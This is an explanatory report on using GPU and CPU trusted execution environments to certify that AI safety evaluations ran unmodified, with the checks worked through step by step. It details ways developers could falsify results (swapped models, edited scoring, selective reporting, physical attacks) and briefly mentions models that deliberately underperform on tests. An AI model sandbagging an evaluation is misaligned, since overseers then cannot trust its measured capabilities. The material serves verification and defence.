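# Attested execution of AI safety evaluations inside GPU trusted execution environments

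## What it would take to prove that a safety evaluation ran as claimed

In attested execution, a computer's hardware signs a statement about the software running on it. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to learn what ran, without trusting the machine's operator. Cloud customers use it to keep their data from the cloud provider. Researchers have proposed it for AI safety evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Outsiders could then check a reported result even without access to the model or the test. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) on which developers run large AI models, already produces such signed statements, but whether they are strong enough to certify an evaluation is an open question.

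Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored low on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and outsiders would like to repeat the test. The developer will not release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because they are expensive to produce and could do harm in the wrong hands. The evaluator who wrote the test will not hand over the questions either, because the developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure what the model had memorized.

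*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to this one. Google DeepMind held the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. The non-profit AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons held prompts that no model had ever processed, about hazards including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The two sides brought the model and prompts together in a protected machine on Google's own cloud, and AVERI's staff judged the answers.

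Outsiders without such an arrangement rely on the developer's assurances. When METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a table of the OpenAI statements its conclusions depended on. One was that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities. METR said it had assumed the statements were true and had not independently verified them.

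### The claim to certify

The claim at issue fits in one line:

> Harness E, with dataset D and settings C, ran unmodified on model M and produced result R at time T.

The evaluation harness E is the software that feeds test items to the model, collects its answers and computes the score. D is the set of test items. C covers settings such as the instructions given to the model, the number of attempts and the randomness of its answers. M is a particular set of weights, fixed before the test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists nearly the same claim among those a developer might one day demonstrate to a regulator without revealing its model's architecture, training data or weights.

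Any part of a reported evaluation result can be false. The developer may have tested a different model, such as a more cautious variant, and reported the score under the product's name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the commercial counterpart, in which a provider covertly serves customers a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Someone may have altered the harness, for instance by editing the scoring script to count a half-useful answer as a refusal, or dropped the twenty test items that drew the model's most harmful answers. The run may have been sound but the score misreported, with 41% written as 14%. Or there may have been no run at all, and the score was invented or carried over from last year's model.

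None of this requires bad faith. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both used an early variant of a virology test. A reader who compares those scores with scores on the final version is comparing results from slightly different sets of questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for certifying benchmark results, described in *Attestable Audits*, and they expect their method to catch honest mistakes such as mixed-up results or the wrong version of a model in deployment.

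The certified claim is also narrow. It can be true even if the test is poor or the model deliberately underperforms, and it does not cover the assurance about suppressed capabilities that METR had to accept. Imamura (2026) adds in *Attestable Audit* that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a certificate shows that this audit gave this result, but not whether others failed. To address this, Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificate prescribe the test configuration in advance.

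### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The string is 64 characters long whether the input is a single word or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. A good formula makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash.

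Publishing a hash in advance creates a commitment. Suppose the developer posts the hash of its weights on Monday and the test runs on Friday. If the software that loads the weights on Friday computes the same hash, it has loaded the same file. If engineers trained the model on Wednesday to refuse questions about viruses, the hashes will differ. A model whose developer has committed to its weights in this way is a committed model. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but only because they are hard to guess. If the developer had instead committed to the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could find out which by hashing both words.

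A digital signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a developer signs "score: 14%" and a journalist misquotes it as 41%, the signature no longer matches. But the signature shows only that the developer issued the statement, which could be false. Evidence about the run itself requires a signing key that the developer cannot use at will, which special hardware can provide.

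### Protected machines and what they sign

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. If an administrator copies the computer's memory while a TEE holds the test items, the copy contains scrambled data. Early TEEs protected a single program. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, so evaluators can run an ordinary Linux harness in it without a rewrite. Intel's CVM technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

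Isolation alone does not prove to a remote party that a program ran in a TEE. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, gives the example of asking a colleague to run a program in a TEE because one does not trust him. If the colleague says he has done so, one still has only his word, and he could have run the program on any machine.

The evidence therefore has to come from the hardware itself, starting with measurements. A measurement is a hash of a component, such as firmware, a disk image or a file, that is recorded by the hardware or by software the hardware has already measured. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, so the firmware measures the operating system, which measures the harness. If someone changes one line of the scoring script, the measurement that covers it changes.

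The processor then puts the measurements into an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, and signs it with a key that only genuine hardware should hold. The chip maker publishes certificates that authenticate the key, so anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. The word "attestation" is used more loosely in AI governance, where RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or transparency. Here it always means hardware-signed attestation.

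The hashes in a report are useful only if someone can compare them with reference values, which are the known-good measurements of each component. If the agreed harness image has a hash beginning 7be1 and the report shows one beginning c04d, a different image was running. For example, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), one of Microsoft Azure's AI services has a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime software and the system prompt.

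The verifier is the person or service that checks that the report's signature traces back to a genuine chip, that the measurements match the reference values, and that the report is fresh. To check freshness, the verifier can send a random number and require it to appear in the report, which rules out a report saved from an earlier run. *RFC 9334*, which sets out the standard vocabulary for attestation, distinguishes the verifier from the "relying party", who acts on the verdict. For example, an audit body might be the verifier and a ministry the relying party.

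The hash of a program identifies it but guarantees nothing about its behaviour, as Imamura stresses, following an argument that Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004. If the developer supplies both the harness and its reference value, and nobody else can inspect the harness, a matching hash shows only that the developer's program ran.

An attestation is reliable only if the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software it depends on, behaves correctly. Trask and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. If the operating system inside the CVM still accepts remote logins, an administrator can wait until the signed report has been sent, then log in and change the code. The report stays valid but no longer accurately describes the code in the CVM. A CVM for evaluations therefore needs a stripped-down system with remote logins and similar access disabled, and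 somebody has to check that they are.

### Why the GPU needs a protected machine beside it

Large models run on GPUs, and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their own confidential-computing mode, which blocks the host's access to protected memory and encrypts the GPU's traffic with the CVM. An attestation from the GPU alone would not cover the harness, because the GPU only does the model's arithmetic. The harness runs on the CPU, where it reads the test items, passes them to the GPU along with the weights, receives the answers and calculates the score.

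Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's H100, that the GPU's confidential mode "cannot operate independently" and must work with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the host. The CVM holds all sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU, and it has full privileges to configure the GPU. The operator controls the path of the PCIe link between them, so data must be encrypted to cross it. The GPU then needs the data unencrypted in its own memory to compute on it.

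The two protected areas thus behave as one. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the CVM has effectively undermined the GPU's protection too. A verifier therefore needs evidence from both chips and evidence that they were working together.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Confidential computing offers two protections that are easily confused. Confidentiality means that nobody saw the data, and integrity means that nobody altered it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines confidentiality as the encryption of the protected machine's memory with keys that the host never possesses, and integrity as the hardware's detection of tampering with that memory. Either protection can fail alone, since a spy who copies the test items without affecting the run breaks only confidentiality, while an operator who changes the final score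 without reading any items breaks only integrity.

The claim that E ran on M and gave R depends on integrity, and it would still be true if every test item had leaked the day after the run. Confidentiality is often why the parties agree to take part. With open weights and public questions, a sceptic can repeat the test and has little need of a certificate. Attestation is most useful where secrecy prevents repetition, and in those cases a developer or an evaluator will refuse to take part unless the machine keeps their material confidential.

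Integrity still depends on confidentiality in one respect, because the hardware's signing key must stay secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign reports about runs that never happened, so a leaked key makes every report signed with it untrustworthy.

### Who distrusts whom

In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide for running models on secret data, the model owner, the data owner and the machine provider each treat the others as threat actors. An evaluation adds people who were not present and must decide whether to believe the result.

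| Party | What it holds | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, and the code that runs the model | Theft of the weights, including by a harness that smuggles them out |
| Evaluator | Test items and scoring method | Leakage of the items into training; a substituted model or an edited test |
| Machine operator | Servers and the software that manages them | Blame for a leak it cannot show it was unable to cause |
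| Regulator, customer or public | Usually nothing secret | A false result, perhaps with the evaluator's connivance |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states might check each other's compliance, suggests a partial answer to the developer's fear of the harness. The developer could confirm that the tests output very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Such a small output could hardly leak the model's weights, but outsiders would also learn less from R.

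All of them must trust the chip maker. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the technology does not remove the need for trust, since the computing provider and the hardware manufacturer could still cheat if they colluded, though neither could do so alone. That is reasonably reassuring for a bank renting servers from a cloud company, because neither the cloud company nor the chip maker has an obvious motive to cheat.

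The bank also benefits from the assumption that its cloud provider's physical infrastructure is trustworthy. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) states this assumption openly, allowing that the provider's software may be hostile but ruling out attacks by the provider that require physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes cloud services built on TEEs as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators.

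In a safety evaluation, the party under examination may own or control the machines. A developer with its own data centre has a stake in the result, and its staff can open the servers. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system for attesting properties of language models, requires that a malicious developer be unable to produce false attestations, but it excludes physical attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping GPUs. Yet the developer that a regulator is checking may itself be the physical attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) observes that the physical security of current devices was not designed for untrusted hardware operators, and researchers have since forged attestations by physical means.

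Imamura would therefore place the machine with a third party that has no incentive to attack either side, and names cloud companies as natural candidates. But some cloud companies also develop frontier models. In the Gemini trial, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

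## What the GPU itself attests: NVIDIA's documents and reverse engineering of the H100

An H100 in confidential-computing mode can show that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip, that it runs firmware NVIDIA has approved and that its protections are on, but not which model it is running. NVIDIA designed this attestation for customers who want to check a rented GPU before sending it confidential data, and who already know which model they will load. Someone checking an evaluation from outside doesn't know which model was loaded, so the GPU's report can supply only part of the evidence.

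### From the fused key to the signed report

The process starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the device identity key, into fuses inside each H100. According to NVIDIA's white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. Outsiders cannot confirm that the copies are destroyed.

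The chip signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, rather than its device identity key. It derives the attestation key at each full reset by combining its fused secret with measurements of the firmware it is loading, so the key stays the same across resets unless the firmware changes. The chip then uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. This one ties the attestation key to one physical H100.

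Gu and colleagues, whose study of the H100 is the most detailed by outsiders, extracted a chain of five certificates from a working machine. From lowest to highest, they are the attestation certificate, the device identity certificate, a certificate for the NVIDIA authority that provisions the chips, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two and the NVIDIA driver supplies the rest. A tampered driver could therefore supply a false root, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

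The verifier also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of these certificates. If NVIDIA learned that someone had extracted the key from a particular H100, it could revoke that chip's certificate, and later checks would fail. Until NVIDIA found out, reports signed with the stolen key would pass.

To ensure that the report is fresh, the verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and the GPU includes it in the report before signing. The report also contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash and a few details of its format. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board that starts the chip. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service lists what the measurements cover: fixed hardware settings, the VBIOS and other firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up,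 the GPU's configuration while it runs, the microcode that the driver loads onto the chip, and some signed proprietary data. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures selected registers that matter most to security.

The verifier then needs reference values, which NVIDIA generates with each build of the driver and the VBIOS and publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Anyone can download these files, and a wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body, gives example file names, including one for version 535.104.05 of the H100's driver. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions in the report, fetches the manifest for each, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them and compares each measurement with its permitted values. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

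The manifests label their entries with generic names such as "Measurement_1", so an outsider can confirm that a record matches NVIDIA's value without knowing which component it describes.

A mismatch can occur without tampering. Some GPUs of the H100's generation permanently switch off faulty memory channels during diagnostics, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so attestation fails on a sound GPU. A failed check during an evaluation would be a reason to update the driver and rerun the test, not proof by itself that the developer had cheated.

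### Who does the checking

A verifier can run NVIDIA's checking software itself or send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in the cloud in its own protected and attested environment, compares the GPU's evidence with the reference values, and returns the result in a signed token. A regulator could then check NVIDIA's signature on the token instead of interpreting 64 hashes.

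The token depends on the service's appraisal policy. In the procedure Nertney describes, the service applies this policy after comparing the measurements, so that the verifier's owner can accept a GPU despite mismatches whose cause the owner knows. The relying party can apply a second policy to the token. Two verifiers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same report, so anyone who relies on a certificate should know which mismatches the policy allowed.

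A verifier that checks the evidence locally doesn't need NVIDIA's verdict, but it still relies on the company, which made the key, certified the chip, published the reference values and runs the revocation service. A verifier that works offline may also miss a recent revocation. Census Labs, a security firm that tested attestation with both Intel's and NVIDIA's services, reported that the main procedures worked as expected. But it also found that nobody outside the vendors could verify the firmware at the base of the chain, and that the way the hardware signs its evidence concentrates trust in the vendors.

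*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA's 2026 article on its newer Blackwell GPUs, explains that attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. The report describes the GPU at the time of signing, which may be hours before an evaluation runs. The H100's design helps with this problem. Nertney writes that the hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset, and that the GPU will not restart its encrypted session with the CVM without being reset and wiped. An early report can therefore remain good evidence if the session never broke, but evidence that the session was unbroken has to come from the CVM.

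### What the report leaves out

In 2026 a user of NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether an attestation report could identify the process, container or model that had run on an H100 at a given time. NVIDIA's documentation shows that it cannot.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in an attestation result, with 31 per GPU in version 3.0. Most record whether a check succeeded: whether the certificates are valid, the nonce matches, the manifests have valid signatures and the measurements match the manifests. Others give the hardware model, an identifier for the chip, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No field contains a hash of the weights, the container (the package containing the evaluation software) or the CUDA kernels (the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU). No field identifies a process, a set of test items or a score.

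The measured components include the GPU's "runtime" states, but a match with NVIDIA's reference values does not show which model the GPU is running. NVIDIA generates those values when it builds a driver or VBIOS, perhaps months before a developer trains the model, so they cannot include the hash of that model's weights. If a developer committed to one set of weights, passed attestation and then loaded a more cautious variant, the GPU's measurements would still match NVIDIA's manifests.

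The report also covers less of the driver than the name "driver manifest" suggests. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the CVM's operating system, and finding that the check against the manifest still passed. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

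The kernel driver negotiates the keys that protect all traffic with the GPU, so someone who replaced it could read the test items or alter the model's answers while the GPU's report still passed. The CPU's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, as the user concluded.

The CVM's report must therefore cover the driver, the harness and the weights, and it must be linked to the GPU's report. Without that link, a genuine GPU report could come from a GPU other than the one running the evaluation. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a CVM and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure.

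### Reconstructing an undocumented system

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, investigated how the H100's protected mode works and whether it does what NVIDIA's documents describe. Published material was of limited help. NVIDIA's overviews name the chip's security processors in diagrams but do not explain their functions in detail, and the patents explain more but in broad legal language. NVIDIA has published the source code for its kernel drivers and attestation tools, but not for the GPU's firmware or the CUDA software that programs use to access the GPU.

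The researchers therefore inferred the closed parts from the open ones. They added recording code to the open drivers, substituted a modified encryption library to see when the closed CUDA software used it, and compared their observations with the patents. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, and they assigned one H100 to a CVM. Their platform did not support using several GPUs together in protected mode, so they could not test that setup, which frontier models usually need.

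They describe four kinds of component that share the work of protecting the GPU:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts early in the boot sequence and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the next processor.
- The GPU System Processor manages the chip's resources and negotiates encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor, known as SEC2, sets up the protected memory, checks signed commands and wipes memory before reuse. It also appears to produce the attestation report.
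- The copy engines move data in and out of protected memory, and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

Outsiders can establish little about the component that signs the attestation report, including which processor it is. An NVIDIA conference talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since a user has to trust both processors anyway.

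When the CVM starts, its driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two protect the eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction of transfer for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the operating system. The GPU System Processor and SEC2 have six keys each. The copy engines' channels also count their messages, so if the machine's operator records an encrypted message and sends it again, the receiver rejects it.

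The team then tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. Registers are small storage locations that hold settings and status information, and an administrator can normally read and change them freely. A program read the main register space in four-byte fields, about 4.2 million in all. With protection off, 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 0.02% (1,042 fields) still returned a non-zero value.

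The firewall evidently works for nearly all of the register space. NVIDIA's engineers have said a few registers must stay accessible so operators can manage the GPU, and the 1,042 fields may contain nothing more sensitive than the chip's temperature. But NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so nobody outside the company can confirm this. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show whether an operator could change any of them. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields are for and why they need to be accessible.

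### Six routes between the CVM and the GPU

The confidential virtual machine (CVM) and an H100 cannot read each other's protected memory, so they exchange data through a shared area that the machine's operator can also read and write. Anything sensitive in that area needs encryption, a signature or both. Gu and colleagues identified and examined six routes through the shared area.

| Route | What they found | What they recommend |
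|---|---|---|
| Management commands from the driver to the GPU System Processor | The GPU and driver encrypt the contents, but most of the surrounding metadata is readable. An attacker could change the position markers in the queue and so reorder, repeat or omit commands | Encrypt the metadata as well |
| Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor | No flaw in the encryption, but large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, which can reveal their size | Make the timing constant or add random noise |
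| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, and one visible pointer reveals when an error occurs. Low risk, since errors are rare | None |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Queue positions and completion signals for SEC2 have no protection, although signatures protect the commands themselves | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory wiping | Commands are signed but readable, and an attacker could alter the signals that report completion | Protect the channel more strongly |
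| CUDA, which runs the model's programs and carries its data | Unknown, because the software is closed | No specific fix, but all sensitive data on this route needs protection |

The researchers decoded 1,588 types of management command and inspected the shared memory to see which parts were readable. To study the timing signal, they recorded 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so an observer could tell that a large transfer had taken place but not what it contained.

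Part of this contradicts NVIDIA's description. Nertney wrote in 2023 that every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, including command buffers and synchronization signals. Gu and colleagues found readable commands on the memory-wiping route and unprotected signals on two routes. The white paper warned that early releases might not support everything it claimed, but the researchers tested later drivers, from the 550 and 570 series. They attribute the gaps to parts of NVIDIA's software that predate the stricter requirements and need updating one by one.

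NVIDIA seems to be changing how it protects memory-wiping commands. Earlier drivers signed them with a general-purpose key, and newer ones have two keys reserved for these commands. One of these keys is for encryption, but the driver did not yet use it when the researchers looked. They suspect that NVIDIA may intend to encrypt the commands later.

Gu and colleagues disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper records no reply from the company.

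### What the gaps mean for a test result

The known leaks are minor for the secrecy of an evaluation. In the presentation of their paper, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". An operator could learn when the GPU was busy, how large some transfers were and which kinds of management command were in progress, but this would not reveal the text of a question about pathogens or the value of a weight. False completion signals on the memory-wiping route might be more serious if they caused the driver to treat memory as clean too early, but Gu and colleagues did not recover any data this way.

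Integrity matters more for the claim that harness E produced result R on model M, and the encryption protects well against direct changes. Each encrypted message carries an authentication tag, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. If the operator changes even one bit of an encrypted test item on its way to the GPU, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails with an error, so the operator cannot swap a dangerous question for a harmless one undetected.

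The unprotected metadata is a smaller weakness. Gu and colleagues conclude that reordering, repeating or omitting commands may partially undermine the integrity of execution, but they did not demonstrate a model producing a wrong result. These commands mostly start up the GPU and manage its resources, so interfering with them would probably crash or stall the run rather than produce a score the attacker chose.

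A cheating developer might not need to choose the exact score, though. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a low score suggests that the model is safe, and a model that gives garbled answers will score low. An attack that only corrupted the computation could therefore help the developer, as long as it didn't cause an error. The evaluator could guard against this by mixing in ordinary questions the model is known to answer correctly, such as school chemistry, and rejecting any run in which the model fails them.

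The biggest uncertainty is the CUDA route, because it carries the weights, the test items and the programs that compute the answers. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which is consistent with encrypted transfers. From this and the design of the other routes, they inferred what ought to be protected, including the settings each program starts with, but they call this speculation. A verifier who accepts an H100's report today is relying on NVIDIA's assurance for the route the result depends on most.

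### The threats NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential virtual machines (CVMs) protect against everything a dishonest developer could do. Its *Trust & Threat Model* lists the attacks that CVMs should stop, such as an administrator reading a CVM's memory or copying unencrypted weights from a disk. It also lists threats they do not stop, including flaws in the software that runs the model, an application that logs its users' data, a compromised administrator of the attestation system, side channels, physical attack and denial of service.

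The first exclusion on the list is a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider. The guest image is all the software that starts inside the CVM, so a developer who supplies it for their own evaluation could rig the test, and the hardware would still protect and attest it. NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or evidence from reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance, which would include safety evaluations.

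Excluding denial of service makes selective reporting easier, because a developer running the test on its own machines could cut the power to a run that was going badly and start another. A register of every run started, including unfinished ones, would expose this.

NVIDIA's documents are not quite consistent on physical attacks. In its 2023 white paper, NVIDIA promised protection against basic attacks, such as fitting a device between the CPU and the GPU to record their traffic, and excluded only sophisticated ones. The newer threat model excludes "physical attack" without making that distinction. It is safer for a verifier to rely on the newer wording, especially when the developer owns the building.

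NVIDIA also offers a form of confidential computing that trusts the host software. It launched this option, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026 for frontier developers that use other companies' servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). According to NVIDIA's documentation, it keeps the owner of the servers out but trusts the tenant's own host software and administrators. That suits a developer worried about its cloud provider. But in an evaluation the tenant would be the developer, and attestation is supposed to remove the need to trust the developer's administrators. An evaluator would have to insist on a CVM, which isolates the test from them as well.

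## How model, test and result are bound into one signed statement

Because the GPU's report does not identify the model, the confidential virtual machine (CVM) has to supply that information. The CVM's processor does not automatically record the model, the test or the score, so software inside the CVM has to hash each one at the right moment and pass the hashes to the processor for signing. The resulting certificate depends on that software and on how complete its list of hashes is.

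### What the processor records, and what it leaves to software

The processor measures a CVM at launch. In Intel TDX, one register holds a hash of the CVM's initial contents, and four runtime registers hold hashes of software that starts later, such as the kernel (the core of the operating system). According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), writing to a runtime register extends it, meaning the processor hashes the old value together with the new one and stores the result. A rogue program that starts after the kernel therefore cannot erase an entry the firmware has already made.

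The launch measurement does not cover the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from protected machines, points out that the weights are loaded from disk after the machine has started. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two workloads on one of the company's machines have identical attestations even if they run different software, because the launch measurement covers only the machine they share. A verifier who saw only that measurement could not tell which model was tested.

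Later information can go into a small free field in the quote. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard from Microsoft and Intel engineers, describes 64 bytes of custom data that can hold a random number, a public key or a hash of something larger. AMD's processors have an equivalent, and according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), their signed report covers both the launch measurement and data that the CVM chooses when it requests the report.

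Sixty-four bytes is not much. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32, so the field has room for two, and an evaluation needs at least seven. The solution is to write all the hashes in a list and then hash the list. A small program called the loader, which starts first and brings in everything else, can do this:

> report data = H( challenge ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(tokenizer) ‖ H(harness) ‖ H(test items) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(GPU reports) ‖ H(result) )

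H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined end to end", and the tokenizer converts text into the numbers a model works with. The challenge is the verifier's fresh random number. The list must be sent with the quote because nobody can recover the entries from the outer hash.

The processor signs whatever 64 bytes the CVM gives it, so a dishonest loader could write down the hash of the committed weights, load different ones, and still get a valid signature. The launch measurement identifies the loader, so a verifier who knows that this loader hashes what it uses can believe the list.

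Two laboratory systems already work roughly this way. In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues define an attested evaluation as hashes of the model, tokenizer, test set and score, together with the GPU's attestation. Schnabl and colleagues bind the hashes of the model, audit code and dataset to the result and publish the attestation in a public log.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) warns that cloud providers do not always expose evidence for the whole software stack, and that customers may have little or no view of the code running inside the confidential VM. If the evidence does not cover the loader, a verifier has no reason to believe the list.

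### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a 1 TB model, and an evaluator has 2,000 short-answer questions about dangerous biology. The test runs on a machine with an Intel TDX processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, whose combined memory of about 1.4 TB can hold the weights. The model, the test and the score in this example are invented.

On Monday the developer publishes the hashes of its weights and tokenizer, and the evaluator publishes the hashes of the harness, test items and settings. Both sides agree on the reference values for the CVM's software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls such a collection a reference manifest and proposes signing it and placing it in a public log beforehand, so that nobody can redefine the correct configuration after seeing a score.

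The run takes place on Friday. The verifier sends its challenge, the CVM starts, and the hashing proceeds in this order:

| What | When | What computes the hash | Where the hash goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial contents of the CVM, including firmware | Before the CVM starts | Intel's TDX module | Launch register |
| Kernel, its start-up options, GPU driver and loader | As each one starts | The software that started before it | Runtime registers |
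| Reports from the eight GPUs | Before any weights leave the CVM | Loader | List |
| Weights (1 TB) and tokenizer | As they enter protected memory, over about 17 minutes | Loader | List |
| Harness, including the code that runs the model | Before it starts | Loader | List |
| 2,000 test items with their answer key (4 MB) | After decryption, before the first question | Loader | List |
| Settings, including the system prompt | Before the first question | Loader | List |
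| The model's answers and the score (280 correct, or 14%) | After the last question | Loader | List |
| The whole list, with the challenge | At the end | Loader | The 64-byte field that the processor signs |

The 17-minute figure assumes a realistic hashing speed of 1 GB per second. Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype took 10 to 28 seconds to hash the inputs and outputs of various tasks, with a 15 GB model making up nearly all of the data. Tinfoil packaged and hashed a 554 GB model in 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At those rates, a 1 TB model would take 11 to 31 minutes. Everything else on the list is small enough to hash in seconds.

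The developer now sends out the quote, the list and the result. The verifier makes eight checks, in an order close to the one that PAL\*M sets out:

1. The quote's signature traces back to Intel, the processor has current security updates, and debug mode is off. This rules out an invented run. The debug flag matters because in debug mode the host can access the CVM's memory, so the operator could interfere with a run on a genuine processor.
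2. The launch and runtime measurements match the reference values. This rules out a dishonest loader, provided that outsiders can connect those values to source code they have inspected.
3. The hash of the list equals the report data in the quote. This rules out edits to the list after signing.
4. The challenge in the list is the one the verifier sent. This rules out last year's result presented as new.
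5. All eight GPU reports pass NVIDIA's checks. This rules out an unprotected GPU, on which the operator could have altered the model's answers.
6. The hashes of the weights and tokenizer are those published on Monday. This rules out a more cautious variant of the model.
7. The hashes of the harness, test items and settings match the agreed ones. This rules out an edited scoring script, twenty missing questions or an added instruction to refuse.
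8. The hash of the published result matches the one in the list. This rules out 41% reported as 14%.

The challenge proves that the processor signed the quote after the verifier sent the number, but the run could have finished earlier, with its result held in the CVM's memory until a challenge arrived. The loader should therefore accept only one challenge, before the first question. The grant-evaluation design adds a timestamp from an outside authority to show that the run also ended before a certain time.

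### Files that change after hashing

The operator controls the disk, so if the loader hashes a weights file and the inference software later reopens it, the operator can swap the file in between. The list will then name the committed model even though a different one answered the questions.

The fix is to hash the copy that the run will use. PAL\*M reads data into protected memory, hashes it there and works only from that copy, which the operator cannot alter. This is easy for 4 MB of test items. A terabyte of weights may not fit into the CVM's memory at once, but the loader can read the weights piece by piece, hashing each piece and sending that same copy to the GPU before reading the next.

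Tinfoil instead uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. The company divides the weights into 4 KB blocks, hashes every block, and hashes groups of hashes until a single root hash remains. It puts the root hash in the kernel's start-up options, which the launch measurement covers. The kernel checks each block against the root hash when reading it, and returns an error if any bit differs. The attestation therefore identifies the model before the machine has loaded any of it.

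The extra hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the model on disk, or 8 GB in the worked example. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, so a five-minute load would take nine minutes. The hashes add no further overhead once the weights are on the GPU. For a single test that lasts hours, the overhead of either method is acceptable.

Some datasets are too large to keep in protected memory, and software may read their records in random order. An ordinary hash would then differ from run to run. For these, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record *d* together with its position *i*, treat each hash as a large number, and multiply the numbers together:

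> fingerprint = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n), modulo a large prime

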